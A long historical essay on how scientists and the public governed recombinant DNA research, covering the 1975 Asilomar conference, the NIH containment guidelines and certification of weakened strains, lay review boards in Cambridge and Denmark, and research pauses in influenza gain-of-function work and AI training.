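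That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment. The idea was to alter the bacteria and vectors so that they would be unlikely to survive or spread if a mistake or a broken filter let them out of the laboratory. Some specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, worked late into the night, and by morning they had designed a safer version on paper.

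The virus group had misunderstood the schedule and written its report on the Sunday night before the conference. All but one of its members thought that most experiments could resume under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. The exception was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with unusual hybrids of SV40 and another virus. A few years earlier, Lewis had persuaded NIH to share such viruses only with laboratories that signed an agreement on precautions. Several of those laboratories then broke the agreement. At Asilomar, Lewis argued in a minority report that animal-virus experiments should wait until researchers had developed safer vectors.

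Lewis lost the argument in the group, but the final text adopted much of his position. A day later the virus group issued a revised report, this time unanimous, favouring both physical and biological containment when researchers put viral or eukaryotic DNA into bacteria. The conference statement then required weakened hosts and vectors for most experiments that put animal-virus DNA into bacteria, with an exception for purified pieces of viral DNA that researchers had shown to be free of tumour-causing regions.

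On Wednesday Donald Brown presented the eukaryote group's report. The group thought foreign DNA might make a bacterium produce a toxin, help it cause disease or live in new places, or get into the cells of a plant or animal. It put all "shotgun" experiments in its highest hazard class. In a shotgun experiment, researchers chop up all of an organism's DNA and insert the fragments into bacteria without knowing which genes each fragment contains. Many researchers were dismayed, because few of them had access to high-containment laboratories.

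That evening, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin, another lawyer, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

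The organisers wrote their statement overnight and gave everyone a copy on Thursday morning. Berg wanted to avoid a series of formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. The participants argued over the details until lunch, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said that they had too. Cohen objected that he had not seen the wording he was being asked to support.

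The NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organisers then edited the text further, which annoyed some participants, and published it in June.

### Turning ignorance into rules

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues admit in the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They set out two principles for working with such poor estimates: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions should also be stricter at the start and change as methods improve and people learn more.

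The statement describes four levels of containment. The precautions at each level add to those at the levels before it.

| Level | Intended for | Main physical precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; plugged or mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
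| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be much more harmful, or harder to treat, than the original | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Organisms with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; all transfers in safety cabinets; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Appreciably less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
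| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks; changes of clothing; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

Researchers still needed to know which level applied to which experiment. Nobody could say how dangerous a new organism would be, so the conference relied on facts that researchers could establish in advance, such as whether the two species already exchanged genes in nature. If they did, the experiment would probably make nothing very new, and minimal containment was usually enough. Joining DNA from bacteria that did not ordinarily exchange genes required at least low containment, and moderate or high containment if either organism caused disease.

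For animal DNA, the containment level depended mainly on how closely the animal was related to humans. Mammals and birds might carry hidden viruses that can infect people, so cloning their DNA required moderate containment and a weakened host and vector. DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only low containment with the safest host and vector available, unless the animal made a dangerous substance such as a toxin. Purified DNA with a known, harmless function could also be cloned under low containment.

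Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The conference had replaced a short list of forbidden experiments with a system of graded permissions. Most of the virus work that the 1974 letter had deferred could resume under moderate containment once researchers had suitable hosts. But the conditions for work on ordinary mammal and bird genes were now stricter than under the moratorium, because researchers needed weakened bacteria that nobody had finished making, while the letter had only asked them to think carefully about such work.

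### The 1976 guidelines

The NIH committee, whose members included Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, spent most of 1975 turning that statement into guidelines. It finished a draft in July, and many scientists wrote to criticise it, mostly for being too lax. The committee appointed a new drafting group, then in December compared three versions line by line and voted on which wording to keep.

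Fredrickson took the proposal to a public meeting in February 1976. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records some of the comments. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that escapes were inevitable and irreversible, and wanted researchers to use microbes that do not live in people or animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* better than any other microbe, which made it the best candidate for a safe host. The ethicist Daniel Callahan thought people who worried about the research should get the benefit of the doubt, but still found the guidelines reasonable. Donald Brown, who had presented the eukaryote group's strict report at Asilomar, found the guidelines too strict.

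After putting further questions to the committee, Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June. They were stricter than the proposal in some respects. For example, the proposal would have allowed modified organisms to be released into the environment once tests left no reasonable doubt that they were safe, but the final version ruled out deliberate release for the time being.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that the scheme separated the two kinds of containment that Asilomar had combined in each risk level. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added restrictions such as limited access and a ban on mouth pipetting. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards and researchers handled open cultures in safety cabinets. P4 was for a few isolated facilities, where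 researchers worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and showered before leaving.

Biological containment had three levels, named after K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with an approved type of plasmid or phage. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, though it can pass through alive, and people taking antibiotics were told not to work with it. EK2 meant a host and vector that researchers had altered and shown in laboratory tests to be very unlikely to spread the foreign DNA. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

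Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had a P level and an EK level. Researchers could sometimes use a lower level of one if they used a higher level of the other. The table shows the minimum levels for some common shotgun experiments.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Other mammals, or birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
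| Cold-blooded vertebrates, embryonic tissue | P2 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do not | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |

The rules were lighter for DNA from embryonic tissue because it is less likely than adult tissue to contain viruses. Experiments with DNA from plants or cold-blooded animals that made dangerous toxins required P3 and EK2 containment.

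The list of forbidden experiments grew to six classes. It still covered dangerous pathogens, genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum toxin, and large cultures that made harmful products, though the committee could exempt large cultures that directly benefited society. The guidelines added the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect new species, and giving microbes drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a useful drug less effective.

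Researchers with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had extended them to their own grantees. The guidelines were voluntary for companies.

### The EK2 test

At Asilomar, "weakened" had meant only that an organism was appreciably less able to multiply outside the laboratory. The EK2 test required that, under conditions imitating the natural environment, no more than one in 100 million host cells preserve the foreign DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism. The same limit applied to phage particles.

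The committee chose one in 100 million because it thought laboratories could realistically measure it, not because it had estimated how much escape would be safe. It expected a typical accident to involve swallowing a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If someone swallowed 1,000 bacteria that only just passed the test, the chance that even one would preserve the foreign DNA would be about 1 in 100,000. Ten litres of a dense culture can contain about 10 trillion bacteria, of which 100,000 might preserve it. Weakening the host therefore gave much better protection against a small accident than against a large spill.

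To make such a host, researchers introduced mutations that made *E. coli* dependent on laboratory food. For example, a strain might need to be supplied with diaminopimelic acid, a building block of the bacterial cell wall, and thymine, a building block of DNA. Other mutations could make it sensitive to bile salts, which are found in the gut. The committee preferred mutations that deleted part of a gene, since these are less likely to reverse.

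A starving bacterium might still pass its plasmid to a healthier neighbour before it died. Plasmids approved for this work could not move between bacteria on their own, but another plasmid could help them across. The committee suggested testing for this by mixing three strains:

1. The weakened host, containing a plasmid with an easily detected gene, such as one for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin.
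2. A donor strain with a plasmid that spreads readily and can help other plasmids to move.
3. A recipient strain in which the test plasmid could survive.

The researchers would put all three in a medium without the nutrients that the weakened host needed, then count how many bacteria of any strain carried the resistance gene over time. Counting only the weakened host would miss any DNA that had moved to another strain. The committee wanted conditions that were realistic but as favourable as possible for the DNA's survival. It also suggested transfer tests with phages, feeding the bacteria to animals, and checking how long they survived in water or after drying on a laboratory bench.

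A researcher who wanted certification sent the data to the NIH committee. The committee evaluated the data and advised the NIH director, who made the decision. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the guidelines, required applicants to explain how they had built the system and provide figures on the stability of its mutations, its survival and its ability to transfer DNA. A subcommittee reviewed this evidence before the full committee did. The appendix also let the director withdraw certification later, and it required anyone who altered a certified system in an important way to submit complete data again.

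By January 1977 NIH had certified the weakened strain χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids, and a modified lambda phage. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA could be done only under P4 and EK2 together.

The test depended on how well a laboratory could imitate a gut or a sewer. Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than people had believed. A measurable threshold gave researchers a clear target, but meeting it did not prove that the bacteria would behave the same way outside the laboratory.

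### One experiment under the rules

In the autumn of 1974, the moratorium did not forbid researchers from cloning, for example, the chicken gene for a protein found in egg white. They only had to weigh the risk that chicken DNA might include sequences from tumour viruses.

After Asilomar, the experiment required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to have limited ability to grow outside it. Suitable bacteria were not yet available, so even researchers who had such a laboratory had to wait.

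Under the 1976 guidelines, a shotgun experiment with chicken DNA required P3 and EK2. The grant application had to estimate the hazards, describe the precautions and include a certificate that suitable facilities and training were available. A university committee could inspect the laboratory, and NIH's scientific reviewers would check the researcher's judgement of the risk. If they could not settle a disagreement, it would go to the advisory committee or to the NIH office that handled recombinant DNA.

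Once NIH had certified χ1776, the researcher could cut up the chicken DNA, insert the pieces into an approved plasmid and grow the bacteria in a P3 laboratory. Most of the bacteria would contain some other piece of chicken DNA, so the researcher would have to search them for the right gene. After finding it and showing that the cloned DNA was free of harmful genes, the researcher could move the work to P2 and EK1.

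Researchers could also start at a lower containment level if the wanted gene made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight before cloning and there was evidence that no harmful genes were present. They could then use either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Purifying the gene first left fewer bacteria to search through, which reduced the chance of cloning something harmful by accident. Brown objected that nobody could guarantee 99 per cent purity.

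### What the delay cost

In early 1976, Brown complained more broadly that requiring EK2 amounted to an "indefinite moratorium". No EK2 system had been certified, and Brown argued that there was no clear procedure for certifying one. Philip Leder was still testing the weakened phage he was building and expected to apply for certification soon. The pause had officially ended in February 1975, but researchers who wanted to clone genes from mammals or birds had to wait at least another year for suitable hosts.

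The containment requirements burdened some scientists more than others. Those moving genes between harmless bacteria that already exchanged them could keep working in ordinary laboratories, while those studying human genes needed one of the country's few P4 facilities, even after χ1776 was ready. Others had to persuade their universities to pay for new safety equipment. The requirements probably favored well-funded laboratories and scientists whose questions could be answered with bacterial DNA, though no one seems to have worked out how much research was lost.

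The benefit is also hard to calculate. By the time NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, experts had concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Grace concludes that the feared hazards were almost non-existent, and that it is unclear how much the precautions would have helped if the hazards had been real. One benefit, regardless of the hazard, was that molecular biologists learned to handle microbes more safely, including the dangerous ones that some of them already used.

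### Why agreement was possible

Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier to achieve. Many of the leading researchers could fit into one conference centre, and several of them had raised the alarm themselves. A scientist who ignored the moratorium would have had to face these people at meetings and when trying to publish. Most new technologies have a research community this small only briefly, if at all. The method was about two years old at the time of Asilomar, and within another decade thousands of laboratories were using it.

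The researchers also depended heavily on one funder, NIH. It could make the guidelines a condition of its grants, which gave most American academic laboratories a strong reason to comply without a new law. People had observed the moratorium without any funder requiring it, but the grant condition helps explain why laboratories followed detailed and expensive rules for years afterwards. Such dependence is unusual once a technology becomes commercially valuable. A few company scientists attended Asilomar, but companies had no products to protect yet. Companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a research agency cannot control it by withholding grants.

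Fear of lawsuits and legislation also helped, because the scientists hoped that acting first would let them write rules they could accept. This motive is common in other industries, and it can produce weak rules when nobody outside has the knowledge or power to reject them. Grace notes that the scientists had careers and experiments at stake as well as the public's safety.

Biological containment gave the two sides something practical to agree on. Researchers who wanted to continue could do so with a weakened strain, and those who feared an escape could insist on testing it first. The people who wanted to do the experiments also had the skills to make the strains. The experiments remained useful because a gene can be copied and studied in a bacterium that would die outside the laboratory. According to Grace, Berg and Baltimore also thought it essential that the conference kept to scientific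 questions, and doubted that its methods would suit a dispute over values, such as the one over stem cells.

This kind of fix may be the hardest feature to reproduce. Someone studying what makes a virus spread between animals cannot remove its ability to spread without ruining the experiment, and an engineer cannot weaken a substance meant to cool the climate so that it has no effect outside the laboratory.

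## Who is invited and who is left out

On the third morning of the 1975 Asilomar conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical American scientists. Its nine signatories were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the team that first isolated a gene, in 1969. They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson records that the conference never formally discussed the letter. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, as saying that most people read it and threw it away.

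None of the nine signers attended the conference. Paul Berg had chosen the guests himself. Two histories agree that he invited Beckwith, but it is unclear whether he invited Jonathan King, another signer. King later said that a lone left-winger among so many participants would have been walking into a trap. A single critic at a meeting that size is unlikely to change the outcome, but the organisers can later cite the critic's presence as proof that the meeting was open.

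Radical groups like Science for the People and many reformist scientists both wanted open discussion of genetic engineering, but they disagreed about the public's role. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains that the radicals wanted the public to help decide which research to pursue and how, while the reformists thought scientists should take the lead in proposing policy because, in their view, only scientists had the expertise to weigh the risks against the benefits.

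### Whose expertise

A convener who chooses the specialists influences which hazards they notice. When Berg was forming the small committee that called for the moratorium in 1974, Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, asked to join. Berg reportedly refused because he wanted cancer researchers. Cohen then learned that the committee had met without any plasmid experts, worried that it would single out his field for restrictions, and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead.

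Few participants at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, the British bacteriologist who had embarrassed the plasmid group by asking about its experience with epidemics, later described the participants as novices "considering hazards that were not even known to exist". Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group's report also dealt with this question, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. More specialists in gut infections might have made the participants less afraid of K-12. But the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view", who might have raised new concerns.

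Anderson still voted for the final statement. He explained many years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Some others may have voted for the Asilomar consensus only because they, too, were not ready to reject it.

### Questions left off the agenda

In the summer of 1971, Berg described his planned tumour-virus experiment at a summer school in Sicily. The students had asked for an evening session on genetic engineering, and about eighty people argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such work at all. According to an account that Cobb quotes, Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but hardly had a chance to speak. Health hazards were the main subject at Asilomar, where Berg had chosen the guests and helped to set the agenda.

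David Baltimore, opening the conference for the organisers, called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. The plasmid group, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, disagreed and wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of their draft. In the last session, some participants tried repeatedly to add a sentence saying that certain experiments were too dangerous ever to perform. They got a weaker one, which said that some experiments should not be done with the containment "available today".

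Cobb wonders why Matthew Meselson was not at the conference. Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had isolated the first restriction enzyme and helped persuade President Nixon to abandon the American biological weapons programme. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that anyone had considered inviting him. Meselson might have made it harder to avoid discussing biological weapons, though a conference statement probably would not have changed what governments did. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. Diplomats took up the legal question separately, and in 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that the treaty covered the technique.

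### The argument over a narrow agenda

Scholars of science and society have criticised Asilomar for decades. According to Botelho, they see it as a case of insular self-regulation. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, summarises two complaints, that the participants treated risk as a technical matter and left out ethical and social questions, and that the organisers left out groups the technology might affect. These complaints are distinct, because a conference could invite trade unions and still discuss only laboratory safety.

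The American debate narrowed during the 1970s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of German and American arguments about the new biology, finds that at the start of the decade people were asking whether scientists should ever alter human beings. By 1975–77 they were arguing about escaped microbes and who should regulate the research. Asilomar was probably not the only cause, and some people noticed beforehand that the broader questions were missing. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a Wisconsin citizen, wrote to remind Berg that James Watson and others had urged the public to discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering.

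The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, has republished part of an essay arguing that self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but creates distrust later. This is plausible but hard to test, because distrust of biotechnology has many sources.

The organisers argued that a wider agenda would have made agreement impossible. Baltimore told the conference that they had dropped the weapons statement because opinion was split, which gives some support to his and Berg's insistence on keeping to scientific questions. Some participants saw a practical question about safety, while others saw a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry. The meeting lasted three and a half days and nearly ran out of time on containment alone. But Berg also had a less neutral reason for keeping the discussion among scientists. In a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*,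 he recalled that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a critical history of the controversy, suggested that the organisers could have asked infectious disease and immunology organisations for nominations, put out an open call for papers, and approached environmental and worker safety groups. He admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. Yet most of these people would have come to talk about safety, so including them need not have widened the agenda much. The organisers' defence therefore justifies the narrow agenda better than it justifies the choice of participants.

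After the 1974 letter, the French government set up one committee to consider the ethics of recombinant DNA research and another, of fifteen specialists, which later used the Asilomar guidelines to define safety limits. Because the committees were separate, a dispute over ethics did not have to delay the containment rules.

Asilomar also avoided some opposition from the other direction. Niels Jerne, a prominent Danish immunologist, agreed to join the organising committee but took no part in its work and did not attend the meeting. He told Berg he had been ill, but a colleague remembered him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong", because scientists should be free to follow their curiosity. Cobb thinks Jerne's presence might have strengthened the position of Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who opposed any declaration, and undermined the agreement the meeting is remembered for.

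### Stanford's patent

In November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA. The inventors, Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium, and both attended the conference. Yi shows that Berg already knew about the efforts to patent the technology. Scientists from General Electric, Merck and the drug company Searle also attended the conference.

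The commercial possibilities were known. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976.

There is little sign that the patent affected the Asilomar rules. Cohen, who might have gained from a quick and popular settlement, voted against the final statement. Still, people who expect to own a technique have reason to prefer discussing how to use it safely to discussing who should control it. One participant later complained that the conference had done little or nothing about the effects of "big-business-driven biotechnology" on universities and society.

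Stanford defended the patent partly on safety grounds, arguing that its owner could control how others used the technique. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. Researchers were soon competing to clone the insulin gene, and a laboratory at Boyer's university broke the containment rules while doing so.

### The Cambridge review board

A very different group reviewed the same research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, and a local weekly ran an exposé. The city council held two hearings in the summer of 1976 before overflow crowds. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) describes a placard that read "No recombination without representation!" and a mayor who talked of Frankenstein bugs in the sewer. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments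 that required P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest levels. Talbot gives the length as six months, which is closer to the time the city needed. The council also voted to set up a review board.

In a letter to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how the city chose the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters of the research, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists. Sullivan answered that the city had a problem because biologists disagreed, that few of them could approach it without preconceived views, and that scientists had an interest in controlling their own experiments. He decided to appoint residents "from different walks of life".

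Talbot lists a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a hospital nurse, an engineer, a practising physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. The professor was Krimsky, the historian who criticised Asilomar for its guest list. None of these people knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed, but the lay board had some of the experience that Anderson found scarce at Asilomar. The physician was a certified specialist in infectious diseases, another member was a public health nurse, and Sullivan named the city's health commissioner as chair.

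Sullivan allowed the board to hire scientific consultants subject to his approval, ask for the universities' laboratory plans, request reports from their safety committees and take questions from residents. The members heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council adopted their report the next month. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the city allowed experiments up to P3 and EK2 (the middle level of biological containment), banned anything more dangerous, and created a five-member committee to oversee the work. The National Library of Medicine reports that the universities also had to include laboratory technicians' representatives on their safety committees and train workers in safety.

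The lay board's additions concerned the people who would be exposed first if something went wrong, and those people had not had seats at Asilomar. Otherwise, the board seems to have spent half a year arriving at roughly what the scientists had already decided. Its ban on riskier work probably had little effect on the universities, since the dispute was about research at the P3 level. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board impressed both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who disagreed with him about it. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement" although he had lost.

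Rice University credits the resulting policies with helping to make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. The policies may have helped by making the rules predictable, but Cambridge also had other advantages, including Harvard and MIT.

Changing who sits on a board does not widen the discussion if the convener sets the same question. Sullivan asked the board to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, so its members had no more reason than the Asilomar scientists to take up patents, weapons or the alteration of human beings.

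### New seats on the NIH committee

The NIH committee that wrote the national guidelines started as fourteen scientists. Science for the People criticized both its membership and its first draft. According to the group's *Gene Implantation*, this criticism and that of others led to an order to reconsider the draft. In 1976 the committee itself suggested adding two lay members, and NIH appointed a professor of government and a bioethicist.

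The revised guidelines of December 1978 brought a larger change. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, professional standards, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or a related field. NIH also appointed scientists from a wider range of backgrounds and gave the relevant federal agencies nonvoting seats. Each university's safety committee now had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

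These changes gave outsiders a permanent place, whereas the Cambridge board had been set up to answer one question. The changes did not give outsiders control, however. Six members out of 25 can raise a neglected issue and ask for reasons, but the scientists can outvote them by voting together. The two community members on a university committee were in an even weaker position if they had to judge technical proposals without anything like the 75 hours of instruction the Cambridge board received.

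### Danish consensus conferences

In Denmark, a public body turned lay review into a procedure that it could repeat. The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament had created to assess new technologies, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. Its method was roughly as follows:

1. The board recruits about fifteen lay people of different ages, backgrounds and occupations who have no special stake in the subject.
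2. They meet for two weekends, read briefing material, decide which questions they want answered and help to choose the experts.
3. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts give their answers and the panel cross-examines them.
4. The panel withdraws to write a report. The experts may correct factual mistakes but may not change the conclusions.
5. The panel presents the report in public, and the board passes it on to members of parliament.

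The second step is the important difference from an ordinary hearing, where officials or specialists choose the topics. A Danish panel more concerned with who will own a technology than with whether it might leak from a laboratory can say so and call witnesses on ownership.

Supporters usually cite the first conference as evidence that the method influences policy. The panel was wary of genetic engineering in animals, and parliament afterwards left animal projects out of a national biotechnology research programme. The panel may have influenced that decision, but politicians might have made the same choice without it. Influence also seems to depend on having an institution ready to receive the report. When organisers tried the method near Boston in 1997, on telecommunications and democracy, no legislature had asked for the panel's advice. The political scientist David Guston evaluated the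 exercise and found no direct effect on policy, although the people involved had learned from it.

The Danish procedure was vulnerable because it depended on public money. The government withdrew the board's funding in the early 2010s, and the board became an independent foundation.

### The facial recognition talks

Members of a consensus panel have no stake in the outcome, but some participants in a stakeholder process may do better if the talks fail. In February 2014 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration began talks on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that used facial recognition. Anyone could take part, and companies, trade associations and privacy groups all did.

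The privacy groups wanted companies to ask for consent before using facial recognition to identify people. After more than a year of meetings, they asked the industry to agree that a company needs permission in an extreme case, when it identifies a stranger by name on a public street. They could not get that agreement, and in June 2015 nine privacy and consumer advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out together.

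The agency continued with the remaining participants, and in 2016 they finished a set of recommended practices. The practices encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition and to consider privacy questions, but did not require consent. The critics who had left did not accept the result, so it could not serve as the shared standard the agency had wanted.

Companies and privacy groups had equal access to the talks, but the companies had a much stronger bargaining position. If the talks failed, the companies could go on as before under federal law, while the privacy groups would have gained nothing. The privacy groups had little to bargain with except the threat to leave, and once they left, they had no further influence on the text. A government promise to write a binding rule if the talks failed would have given the companies more reason to compromise. Illinois already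 had a binding rule, a 2008 law that required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

### Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 historians and biologists held a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same conference centre, called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They had the old complaints in mind. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, counts more than 300 participants, over twice as many as in 1975. They included undergraduates, Nobel laureates, regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and journalists. The organisers also recruited 60 "next-generation leaders". Brenner had remarked after the first conference that older scientists did the real talking while the young ones kept quiet. This time, younger researchers helped organise the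 meeting and ran some of its discussions.

In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thought it was appropriate to put the experts in a room in 1975, because so few people did the work that they could keep it more or less under control. Now that the tools are cheap and widespread, he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how the science proceeds.

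The agenda was wider too. The participants discussed research on pathogens and biological weapons, a subject Baltimore had excluded. They also discussed the combination of AI with biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and how people imagine biotechnology's future. The younger group raised the commercial use of biological resources from places such as the Amazon, and wanted Indigenous views to count in decisions about it.

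With so many people and subjects, the organisers had participants draft separate statements, called entreaties, instead of trying to get everyone to approve one. Participants would revise and sign these after the meeting. The organisers would publish an entreaty if at least 30 participants, about a tenth of those who attended, agreed to be named as its authors or supporters. They could therefore publish an entreaty even if most participants disagreed with it. The rule protects minority views of the kind that Science for the People held in 1975. It also means a funding agency could not adopt the result as interim rules the next day, the way NIH did with the first Asilomar statement.

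Some participants were frustrated that they had not got further. On the release of engineered organisms, for example, they considered environmental safety levels modelled on those for laboratories, but talked more about how to reach a decision than about where to draw the lines. Joff Silberg, a biologist at Rice University, called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race".

The longer guest list did not satisfy every critic either. According to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, organisations concerned with farming, ecology and human genetics argued in their own open statement that tighter controls on risky virus research might have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic if it began in a laboratory. One signatory still objected that the 1975 conference had let scientists regulate themselves.

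## Pausing research while the risks are assessed

Before those groups asked for tighter controls on virus research, influenza scientists had paused some of it themselves in 2012, and the US government had stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017. Biologists have since called for a halt to one line of research that no one can do yet, and in 2026 an AI company twice stopped training some of its own models.

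These pauses are easier to compare by looking separately at what work stops, who can stop it, what people need to learn in the meantime, and what ends the pause. If nobody knows what they are trying to learn, a pause only postpones the argument. The 1974 moratorium had a planned ending, the conference that followed it. A pause without one may last indefinitely or stop when people lose patience.

| | Pathogens: US funding pause, 2014–2017 | Mirror life, since 2024 | AI: OpenAI's pauses, 2026 |
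|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | New federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Making mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet do | Some training and testing of the company's most capable models |
| Who can stop it | The US government, for research it funds | Researchers and their funders | OpenAI |
| What people need to learn | How large the risks and benefits are | Whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as feared | Whether the models behave safely and the safeguards hold |
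| What ends it | A new review procedure | Strong evidence of safety, though nobody has defined a test | OpenAI's own judgement |

### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term also covers much harmless biology, which has made it difficult to write rules for this research.

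In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They would keep studying how easily natural strains spread, since those strains were a threat regardless of laboratory research.

The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments consider how to oversee it. They did not name any finding that would persuade them to stop the work. The pause was meant to last sixty days, but that proved too short and it lasted about a year. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries whose authorities had settled the conditions for the work, while laboratories with American funding had to wait for new US rules. Journals had published both ferret studies during the pause, so it delayed further experiments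 without preventing the spread of the findings that had caused the alarm.

### The funding pause and its risk assessment

The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The government withheld new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

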